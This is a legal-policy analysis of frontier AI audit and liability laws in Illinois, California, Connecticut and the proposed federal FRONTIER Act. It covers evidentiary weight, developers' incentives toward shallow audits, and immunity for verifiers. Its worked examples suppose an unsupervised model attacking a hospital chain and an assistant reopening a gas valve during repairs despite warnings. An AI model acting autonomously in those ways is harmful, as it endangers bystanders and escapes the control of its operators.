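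California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same definitions and framework duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires an audit. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York dropped its audit rule during negotiations. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York expressly bars private suits, as Illinois does. California has no such bar, although only its attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53.

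In California and New York, a plaintiff starts with what the developer has published about itself. Illinois adds an outside auditor's account, which the developer must post online, so a plaintiff in any state can read it. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, a developer can follow federal rules instead of the Illinois ones only if the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict.

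### The audit report in an injury suit

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside specialists will test every new model's hacking abilities before release. In 2028 the auditor finds that the developer skipped the test for one model and recommends a fix, but the developer does nothing. In 2029 the developer skips the test for another model. That model, acting without supervision, attacks a hospital chain that has no contract with the developer and does $1.5 billion of damage to the chain's property. The chain sues for negligence. No court has yet decided such a case under the Act, so the best guide is general American tort law, though Illinois courts may depart from it on some points.

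The hospitals could probably use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Courts usually ask whether the broken rule was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that happened, and an unsupervised cyberattack on this scale is the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. A user who lost $2,000 to the same model would find it harder to rely on the Act. The violation must also have caused the harm. Skipping a hacking test may well have done so, but publishing the framework a week late would not have.

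The developer would reply that the legislature refused to let private parties enforce the Act, and that the hospitals are trying to do so anyway. The hospitals would point to section 30 and argue that they are bringing an ordinary negligence claim, in which plaintiffs have long been able to cite violations of safety laws. Even if the judge agreed, the effect of a violation would vary by state. Some courts treat an unexcused violation as conclusive proof of carelessness, while others let the jury weigh it with the other evidence.

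If the auditor had instead found full compliance, the report would help the developer but probably wouldn't decide the case, since compliance alone rarely does. It would show only that the developer had kept its promises, and the hospitals could argue that those promises were too weak. They could also ask whether the auditor had ever examined the model that attacked them. California has a separate law on how much weight such evidence carries, but Illinois has left that to judges and juries.

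The developer may have redacted the finding about the skipped test from the published report. If the hospitals sued, they would ask for the unredacted version in discovery, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. They would have a good chance of getting it. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption covers only copies held by state officials. SB 315 doesn't give AI audits the privilege that some states give environmental audits. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document.

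The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has "a frontier model" in deployment, plus five years. Levi and colleagues take this to mean the life of the model. If the phrase covers any frontier model, a developer that keeps releasing them could never discard a report. Under either reading, the report should still exist if a lawsuit takes years to reach discovery.

The developer has a better chance of withholding what it tells its lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and Cooley suggests that developers review its role in their audits. The privilege would be hard to apply to a report that the law requires and the developer must publish, but it might cover a trial audit, which Levi and colleagues suggest running before the duty begins to find and fix problems. If the company's lawyers commissioned the trial to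 give legal advice, plaintiffs might never see its results, though they could still seek the underlying test records. The trial could make the system safer but leave injured people with less evidence.

The 2028 finding would probably be the most damaging document in the case. The hospitals can use it to prove that the developer had a written warning a year before the attack, without showing that the auditor was right about everything. It could also raise the damages. Many states allow punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, against a defendant that consciously disregarded a serious danger. Ignoring a written warning might meet that standard, though ordinary carelessness usually doesn't.

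A published finding may affect deployers too. A bank that read about the skipped test and installed the model anyway could have to explain that decision to its customers.

### Why a developer might want the auditor to find less

Because ignoring a finding can be very expensive, a developer has a strong reason to fix whatever the auditor finds, but it may also prefer an auditor who finds little.

Suppose a model has a flaw that creates a 1% chance of a $500 million harm, an expected loss of $5 million. Fixing the flaw costs $3 million and removes the risk. A thorough audit would find the flaw, and a narrow audit that costs the same would miss it. With no warning on record, the developer expects to pay 40% of the victims' losses. If it has ignored a warning, it expects to pay all of the losses plus an equal amount in punitive damages.

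| | Chance of harm | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow audit misses the flaw | 1% | $2m |
| Thorough audit, developer fixes the flaw | 0% | $3m |
| Thorough audit, developer ignores the finding | 1% | $10m |

Once the auditor records the finding, the developer's best option is to fix the flaw. But before hiring an auditor, the developer has an even better option, which is to choose the narrow audit. That choice leaves victims with $3 million of uncompensated expected losses. The developer would prefer the thorough audit only if it expected to pay more than 60% of the victims' losses even without a recorded finding. So a developer has less reason to avoid findings where injured people can win in court without them.

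A developer can narrow its audit under the Act in several ways. It can put few firm promises in its framework, since those are what the auditor checks. The report only has to describe "material" deviations, so the developer can hire a firm that is slow to call a deviation material. If the auditor does record a broken promise, the developer can remove that promise from the framework and publish its justification within 30 days, so the next year's audit won't check it. The developer has no duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The limits on note-taking and copying have a good security reason, but they also leave fewer documents for a plaintiff to demand.

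There are some checks on this. A misleading statement about compliance is itself a violation, and the law protects employees who handle safety incidents from retaliation if they report a substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general. A plaintiff could also tell the jury that the developer bought a shallow audit to avoid learning the truth. These checks depend on someone outside the audit finding out what it missed.

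### "All liability and no standards"

Trade groups objected that the audit requirement would expose developers to liability without giving them standards to follow. Chamber of Progress called it "all liability and no standards", according to da Costa's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that the group's partners include Google, Apple and Amazon. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (2026), NetChoice asked the governor to veto the bill or at least remove the audit clause. It argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties of up to $3 million.

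In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA wanted the state to first study whether qualified auditors exist, as Virginia is doing. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) complained that the bill had no clear safe harbour and didn't clearly address liability when downstream users modify a model.

"All liability" is an exaggeration, because the fines are small for companies of this size and the Act gives injured people no new claim. The complaint about standards is much stronger. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but nobody has yet agreed on any for the safety of frontier models. Qualified auditors are also scarce. According to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI startups, said that no company in the United States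 is accredited to audit frontier models. He also objected to the cost for startups, but the $500 million revenue threshold exempts nearly all of them.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. Latham & Watkins warns that accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and that safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

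The NYU Stern Center expects the law to create demand for auditors, and thinks the 2028 start leaves enough time to train them and develop methods. There may be enough auditors by then, but it is less certain that the standards will be demanding. Until standards are agreed, a developer can't be sure what will satisfy the attorney general, and an injured person will find it hard to prove that an auditor did too little. If auditors are scarce, they can also insist on contracts that limit their liability.

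OpenAI and Anthropic broke with the trade groups and testified for the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI presented the three state laws as the start of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised the bill's "enforceable accountability". Lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the start date by a year and added the clause on private suits.

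### The shield in SB 3444

A few weeks before the votes on SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which dealt with liability directly. Under this bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer could have avoided liability for "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it.

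To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, publish a transparency report at release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Nobody outside the company had to check the documents. The protocol only had to summarise "whether and how" the developer would use third parties to assess risk. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow certain European Union safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

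A developer that published the documents and followed its protocol but was otherwise careless would have owed nothing to victims of a critical harm. This protection applied only if the harm was large enough. If an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that injured nobody, the same developer could have owed $900 million for $900 million of damage, but nothing for $1 billion of damage.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the bill focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. A competing bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Lawmakers did not include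 SB 3444's liability shield in SB 315, which leaves existing claims intact.

Outside audits could have helped victims even under SB 3444, because its liability shield didn't protect reckless developers and ignoring an audit finding is good evidence of recklessness. But the bill didn't require audits, so victims would have had to prove more than carelessness without the document most likely to prove it.

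## California and Connecticut: how much an audit counts in court

The shield in SB 3444 would have protected developers even if nobody outside the company had checked them. A California bill, SB 813, was stricter as first written in 2025. It would have given a developer an advantage in court if its model hurt someone, provided an outside body had certified the model. Lawmakers rewrote almost all of the bill before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The law doesn't require developers to get an audit, and it treats an audit as one piece of evidence among others in a lawsuit.

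### How SB 813 lost its presumption

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of the bill's successive versions. In the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms. Each organization applying for designation would have needed a plan for high-impact risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act autonomously. The certifiers would have approved AI models and applications, and withdrawn approval from any that stopped meeting their requirements.

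The reward for developers was a rebuttable presumption that they had taken reasonable care. It applied in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage if the model was certified at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could still try to prove that the developer hadn't taken reasonable care.

A later version dropped the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. It also replaced the certifiers with independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside assessors that the state designates. *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the bill as it stood on 16 June 2026. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with California law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The analysis lists no rule about how much an audit would count in court.

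Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored that version, which in California means it was the outside group behind the bill. AI safety organisations supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The bill no longer contained the presumption by then, so the safety groups were backing outside assessment that brought developers no legal reward. For the same reason, the two sides' positions don't show who got the presumption removed.

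The final version dropped the planned commission and gave a smaller role to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency will set criteria for IVOs and convene working groups to identify standards, but the law doesn't require it to write minimum and advanced standards of its own. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the signed text, the state Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 on 30 August. The signed law also contains a sentence on audits in lawsuits, which the June analysis doesn't cover.

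### One injury claim under four rules

A legislature can decide how much weight a passed audit carries in court, from none to decisive. Suppose a gas company uses an assistant, built on a developer's model, to open and close valves. The assistant reopens a valve during repairs, causing an explosion that injures a woman walking past. She has lost $2 million and has no contract with either company, so she sues the developer for negligence.

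Eight months earlier, the developer had passed an outside audit of how it tests its models. The woman's expert will testify that a cheap test would have shown that this model ignores repair warnings. The table's chances of winning are invented, and they assume that the audit report is favourable and that jurors give it some weight.

| Legal effect of the audit | Who must prove what | Her chance of winning | Expected payment |
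|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | She must prove carelessness, and the jury never hears about the audit | 60% | $1.2m |
| Relevant evidence | She must prove carelessness; the developer can use the audit and she can attack it | 50% | $1m |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer must prove that it passed; she must then overcome the presumption of care | 40% | $800,000 |
| Complete defence | The developer must prove that it passed; its carelessness no longer matters | 0% | $0 |

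An audit has no effect in court only if a rule keeps it out of the trial. If the legislature says nothing, as in Illinois, the audit can be used as relevant evidence, because courts generally admit whatever helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact. An audit recommendation that the developer had ignored would help the plaintiff rather than the developer, as in the Illinois hospital example.

The presumption's effect is harder to determine. It may add little, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the developer was careless. California's Evidence Code recognises two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The weaker kind no longer applies once the other side produces enough evidence to support the opposite finding. The woman's expert would supply that evidence, and the jury would then decide as usual. The stronger kind requires the other side to disprove the presumed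 fact. The woman already had roughly that burden, but jurors who are told to start by assuming the developer was careful may be harder to persuade.

A presumption of care would most hurt a plaintiff who can prove little beyond the accident itself. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. If the presumption cancelled that inference, a plaintiff without an expert or internal documents could lose before trial. That could happen often with AI, because the developer holds most of the records of how it tested the model.

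A presumption of care would matter less if the woman could sue under the stricter forms of product liability, which don't depend on care. A complete defence could block that claim too, depending on how the legislature worded it.

If the developer has a complete defence, she could still sue the gas company. The company may have been careless in letting an assistant operate valves without a human check, and if so, some of the loss would move from the developer to the deployer. If the gas company was careful, or can't pay, she bears the loss.

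The table also gives a rough idea of how much safety an audit has to deliver in return for its legal effect. If the audit counts for nothing in court, people injured in accidents like this one recover 60% of their losses from the developer on average and are left with 40%. Under the presumption they are left with 60%. Auditing would therefore have to prevent a third of the accidents before victims as a group were no worse off. With a complete defence it would have to prevent 60% of them. Even as relevant evidence, a favourable audit would have to prevent 20%. (These figures leave out anything the gas company pays.)

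### What the signed law changes

California chose the approach in the second row of the table. Section 8898.4(b) applies to suits claiming that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. In those suits, the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The words "not conclusive" rule out a complete defence, and the section creates no presumption. The word "relevant" adds little to the ordinary rules of evidence. It stops a plaintiff or developer from arguing that an audit is irrelevant, but a judge could presumably still exclude a report that would mislead the jury more than inform it, or that breaks the hearsay rules.

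A law-firm summary published by Mondaq says the section's exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor and that audited companies may have some protection. The section's wording is more neutral than this reading, and an injured person can also rely on it to put an unfavourable audit before the jury.

It also refers only to whether an audit was performed, so it would apply even if the auditor found serious failures. A jury would learn almost nothing from that fact alone, so both sides would have to argue about what the auditor examined and found. In the gas case, they would argue about whether the audit covered how the model handled repair warnings, and whether the developer had changed the model in the eight months since.

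The 2025 presumption protected only developers, but any defendant that developed, modified or used the system can use the signed section. The gas company could therefore cite the developer's audit as a reason for trusting the model. The woman could answer that an audit of the developer's testing is no evidence that letting the model operate valves unsupervised was sensible.

Another difference is that the section doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit. Hiring one therefore gives a company no advantage in court, except that a jury may find a state-designated assessor more believable. The audit must follow a standard identified under the law, but the agency hasn't yet decided which standards qualify. A developer could still offer another audit, such as the one Illinois will require, under the ordinary rules.

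Liability can't rest "solely" on a failure to meet a standard, so a plaintiff can presumably still use the failure alongside other evidence. She might also argue that a careful developer would have bought an audit even though the law didn't require one. The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately left audits voluntary. That reply has some force, but the owner of the tugboat without a radio lost even though it could have made a similar argument.

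SB 813 doesn't say whether a careless auditor is liable to people who are injured. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. An auditor that is removed could lose future business, but removal wouldn't compensate the injured. So the signed law shifts very little of the residual risk, unless juries give narrow reports more weight than they deserve.

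### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is trying IVOs on a smaller scale. Public Act 26-15 provides for a pilot of up to five from July 2027. A Connecticut court would weigh an IVO's verification as ordinary evidence of care unless an express rule made it a presumption or a complete defence.

Five organisations are enough to find out whether verifiers can get the access they need and agree on methods, but probably too few to show that verification reduces harm. Serious accidents are rare, and if companies can choose whether to take part, the careful ones may volunteer first. Their good record would then be weak evidence of the verifiers' effect. It would be more informative to record what each verifier found, whether the company fixed it, and whether the company would have found it anyway.

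### The case for a shield, step by step

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), made the best-known proposal for giving audited developers more legal protection than California did. In 2025 he suggested that government should authorise and oversee private certifiers of frontier AI. Developers that chose to join would get protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. Fathom has promoted a similar system built on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The 2025 version of SB 813 offered weaker protection than Ball's proposal because a plaintiff could rebut the presumption, but its digest didn't limit the presumption to misuse.

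The argument starts from real problems with negligence law. Judges and juries decide what would have been reasonable only after an accident, usually without knowing the technology well, and courts in different states may disagree. A developer can't be sure in advance what will satisfy them. But this uncertainty has some benefits. A developer that doesn't know exactly what the law requires may take extra precautions, and a jury can respond to a danger that no standard-setter foresaw.

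Supporters also argue that private experts can write better standards than courts or legislatures, and update them faster. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the standards should come from independent experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology". Speed is an advantage because audit findings can go out of date within weeks. But a certifier that depends on developers for work may adapt its standards in their favour. Rif Saurous, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Saurous works for a testing organisation and so has a reason to play the problem down. To guard against this pressure, the 2025 bill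 would have relied on conflict-of-interest rules and on the attorney general's power to refuse a certifier a new term.

The argument's next step, that developers won't submit to demanding checks unless they get something in return, was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. According to the committee's analysis, Anthropic wanted to work out a testing system by trial and error in 2024, but called for compulsory outside testing in June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government should be able to block the release of models that fail. A legislature can also require the audit, as Illinois did, and then it doesn't need to offer developers anything to get their consent.

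The signed version of SB 813 will partly test this step, because it offers a voluntary audit with only a small legal reward. Audits of the largest developers will be weak evidence, since Illinois will require them from 2028 anyway. If smaller developers and deployers also buy audits that meet California's standards because customers or investors ask for them, a shield was unnecessary. If hardly any do, Ball's side will have a better argument.

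Even if developers need a reward, the shield is worth having only if certified models are much safer, and nobody has the data to show this yet. In the gas example, certification had to prevent a third of accidents to make up for a presumption, and a limited audit that mostly checks documents may prevent far fewer. Laufer's worry that companies buy just enough compliance to shift blame also applies, because a developer would want the cheapest certificate that earned the protection. One good feature of the 2025 bill was that the model had to be certified at the time of the injury, so a developer couldn't earn the presumption once and keep it indefinitely after letting its safeguards lapse. It would still have been protected for injuries that happened before the certifier noticed the lapse.

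Ball's focus on misuse strengthens the argument in one respect, because a developer has little control over a determined criminal. But the developer has some control over how much the model helps the criminal, and the criminal can rarely pay for the harm. A narrow shield could cover only misuse that no careful developer could have prevented, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues favour. But a developer that took reasonable care should already win most of those suits, so the shield would mainly save it legal costs and uncertainty. A broader shield would protect careless developers and leave the people they injured to bear the losses.

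### Who may sell an AI audit

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Mondaq reports that from 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. IVO status is an optional tier above registration.

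To register, an auditor must describe its services, list the laws it audits against, and submit an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign to an audit anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the client company within the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants in good standing already count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

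These rules don't stop the client from choosing and paying its auditor. SB 813 expressly lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The rules on reports may matter more to an injured person. Each report must set out its scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must sign a compliance statement and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. In the gas case, the woman's lawyers could use the stated limitations to show that nobody had tested how the model handles repairs.

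### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The order moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The registry seems to have a later deadline, since Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) says the order requires the agency to complete key work on it by 1 December 2027. The law-firm summary gives May in one passage and December in its list of deadlines, so it probably mixed up the two dates.

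The order also asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to California law by 16 November 2026. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one idea was to require frontier companies to host an IVO inside their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations. Another was to have IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce. The experts were also asked to consider an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", that an IVO would test continually.

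The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes much further than SB 813. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state, not companies, should set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously, and send the state their unredacted findings.

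Continuous assessment with good access matters more than whether verifiers work inside the laboratories. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need. Although he is campaigning for the plan, he concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth.

Such a system could catch problems that a yearly visit would miss, including a change made after the last audit. Every large developer would have a verifier, so having one would no longer suggest to a jury that a developer had taken unusual care. The jury would have to look at what the verifier found.

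Wiblin also reports that companies would have to prove that they comply with the standards, and that a court could require this proof before allowing further model development. The company would then bear the burden of proof in a dispute with the state, but the woman in the gas case would still have to prove carelessness. None of the proposals on the governor's list changes who compensates injured people.

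According to CalMatters, the experts also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies and that a surcharge on audit fees could help fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make thorough audits relatively more expensive if companies still chose how much auditing to buy, but it would do less harm if the state fixed the scope.

The report deals only with catastrophic risk, which California defines much as Illinois does. That definition would probably exclude the gas explosion and harm to a child from a chatbot. But the report argues that licensed auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later.

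All of this needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted for it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session. The drafters will have to decide whether injured people can obtain the unredacted findings sent to the state. If they can't, a regulator might act on a verifier's warning while the victims lack their best evidence.

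## The FRONTIER Act: auditors who cannot be sued

Neither Illinois nor California has decided what a careless auditor owes to people hurt in a disaster. A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make licensed auditors immune from nearly every lawsuit over a catastrophe. The Commerce Department would license these auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess the biggest AI developers.

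Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft the two had released in June. That draft already relied on IVOs overseen by Commerce, as ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported.

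Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month and might go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. The July text is the latest complete version.

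### A yearly audit and a continuing assessment

Section 4(c) would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO under section 5. Both size tests are based on the previous three years.

| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
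| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
| Who does the work | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by Commerce |
| Reports | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and Commerce at the same time |

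The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, though the auditor would also get access to the developer's staff. The Act would cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much, which Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would exclude.

An IVO would have to judge whether the two weeks of bioweapons testing promised by the framework in the earlier example is enough. This requirement largely answers the NYU Stern Center's complaint about Illinois, but only for the largest companies.

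After each IVO report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate, and the opinion goes to Commerce. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days.

A developer that skips either check would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that went a year without an audit could owe up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the bill gives injured people no new claim against developers.

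Section 5 doesn't itself require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, although Commerce could require corrective action by regulation. If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, and disobeying carries fines of up to $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that sponsored California's bill, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

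### How much catastrophic risk the bill accepts

An IVO would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each of them is. In effect, this is a legal definition of tolerable residual risk:

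Expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk has roughly the same meaning as in Illinois, including the $1 billion threshold for property damage. Smaller accidents don't count against the model in this test, however many there are.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Its expected catastrophic loss is $20 billion, so it passes. An equally dangerous model with expected benefits of $15 billion would fail. The permitted risk rises with the model's expected benefits, so a developer with an optimistic forecast could justify more risk.

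Now suppose that a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, preventing $10 billion of expected losses, 200 times its cost. The model passes without it, and the definition doesn't cover whether a cheap precaution could reduce the risk further. Courts usually consider that when they decide negligence, as in the tugboat case. So a developer could meet the federal standard and still be careless under state law. Commerce could narrow the gap by including a search for cheap safeguards in its minimum requirements for IVOs' assessments.

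The test also adds everyone's gains and losses together. A model could pass because it saves its customers a lot of money, even if it exposes people who never use it to a small chance of death. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh lives against money or require those who benefit to compensate those harmed.

### What section 5(q) takes away

Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune from suit and liability, under federal and state law, for "all claims for loss" connected with a catastrophic risk that materializes. The immunity applies only if the IVO had assessed the model and held a licence at the time. Losing the licence later wouldn't remove it. Because the clause covers all claims, it would probably also stop a developer that had paid the victims from suing its IVO for a contribution.

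The immunity has one exception, a new federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies. Willful misconduct under that definition is harder to prove than recklessness, because the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

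The plaintiff must prove both the misconduct and its link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed section 5 and Commerce's regulations, guidelines and recommendations has not committed willful misconduct. This protection matters most if Commerce's rules are weak. An IVO could realise that the prescribed tests were missing a serious danger, run them anyway, and use its compliance as a defence. It would still have to report any material information it had, because the lead assessor must certify that the report omits none.

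The case must go to federal court, and the plaintiff gets no discovery until the IVO has had a chance to move to dismiss and the judge has ruled on any such motion. She would therefore have to describe the IVO's state of mind in some detail before seeing its emails. The published report or documents from a separate suit against the developer might help. A freedom-of-information request to Commerce probably wouldn't, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials.

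Suppose that 60 patients also died when the unsupervised model attacked the hospital chain, which lost $1.5 billion of property. The IVO had skipped half its planned tests and called the developer's safeguards adequate. The hospital chain has no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO lied on purpose, because the exception covers only death and serious injury. The patients' families can sue, but they will lose if the IVO was merely careless, and probably also if it was reckless.

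The law that gives vaccine makers legal protection also set up a federal fund to compensate people seriously injured by their vaccines. The FRONTIER Act adopts the same kind of protection but doesn't create a fund.

The yearly auditor under section 4(c) gets no such protection, because the immunity covers only licensed IVOs.

| Loss | Claim against a licensed IVO | Claim against an unlicensed section 4(c) auditor |
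|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury in a catastrophe | Only for willful misconduct | Ordinary state law |
| Property damage or minor injury in a catastrophe | None | Ordinary state law |
| Any loss in a smaller accident | Ordinary state law | Ordinary state law |

The firm that checks whether a developer kept its promises can be sued for carelessness, although a bystander suing under ordinary state law might still lose, as in Illinois. Oddly, the firm that decides whether the model is safe enough can't be sued for carelessness. An audit firm might gain protection for both jobs by getting a licence and doing both for the same very large developer, because section 5(q) protects the firm from claims over a catastrophe without specifying which work the claim must concern.

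The size threshold also has an odd effect, similar to the one in the rejected Illinois bill SB 3444. An IVO could be liable for its share of a $900 million loss that injured nobody, but not for any of a $1.1 billion loss. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so an IVO claiming immunity may have to argue that the disaster was foreseeable, perhaps after telling Commerce that the developer had the risk under control.

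Specialist testers may not be protected either. An IVO can hand part of an assessment to a subcontractor, which "shall stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations. The bill doesn't specify whether the subcontractor also takes on the IVO's immunity.

### Whether losing a licence would deter careless IVOs

The bill sets fines for developers but none for IVOs. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent anything material in a report, and a general federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. The main sanction for ordinary carelessness is losing the licence.

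Section 3(c)(2)(C) tells Commerce to write rules on when it must revoke a licence. Subclause (iv) would require revocation if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation, even if the IVO wasn't careless. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the fix. Fathom, which wants IVOs to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", presents this power as the check on them.

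The rule gives IVOs a strong reason to put problems in writing. That helps injured people who later sue the developer. But IVOs may also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings easier to miss.

Whether the threat makes an IVO more careful depends on how much the licence is worth and how likely the IVO is to lose it. Suppose a licence is worth $30 million in future profits. More thorough testing would cost the IVO an extra $1 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $1.5 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The testing would prevent $15 million of expected losses a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows what the testing is worth to the IVO, assuming that the IVO always loses its licence after a catastrophe and that victims always win when the law lets them sue.

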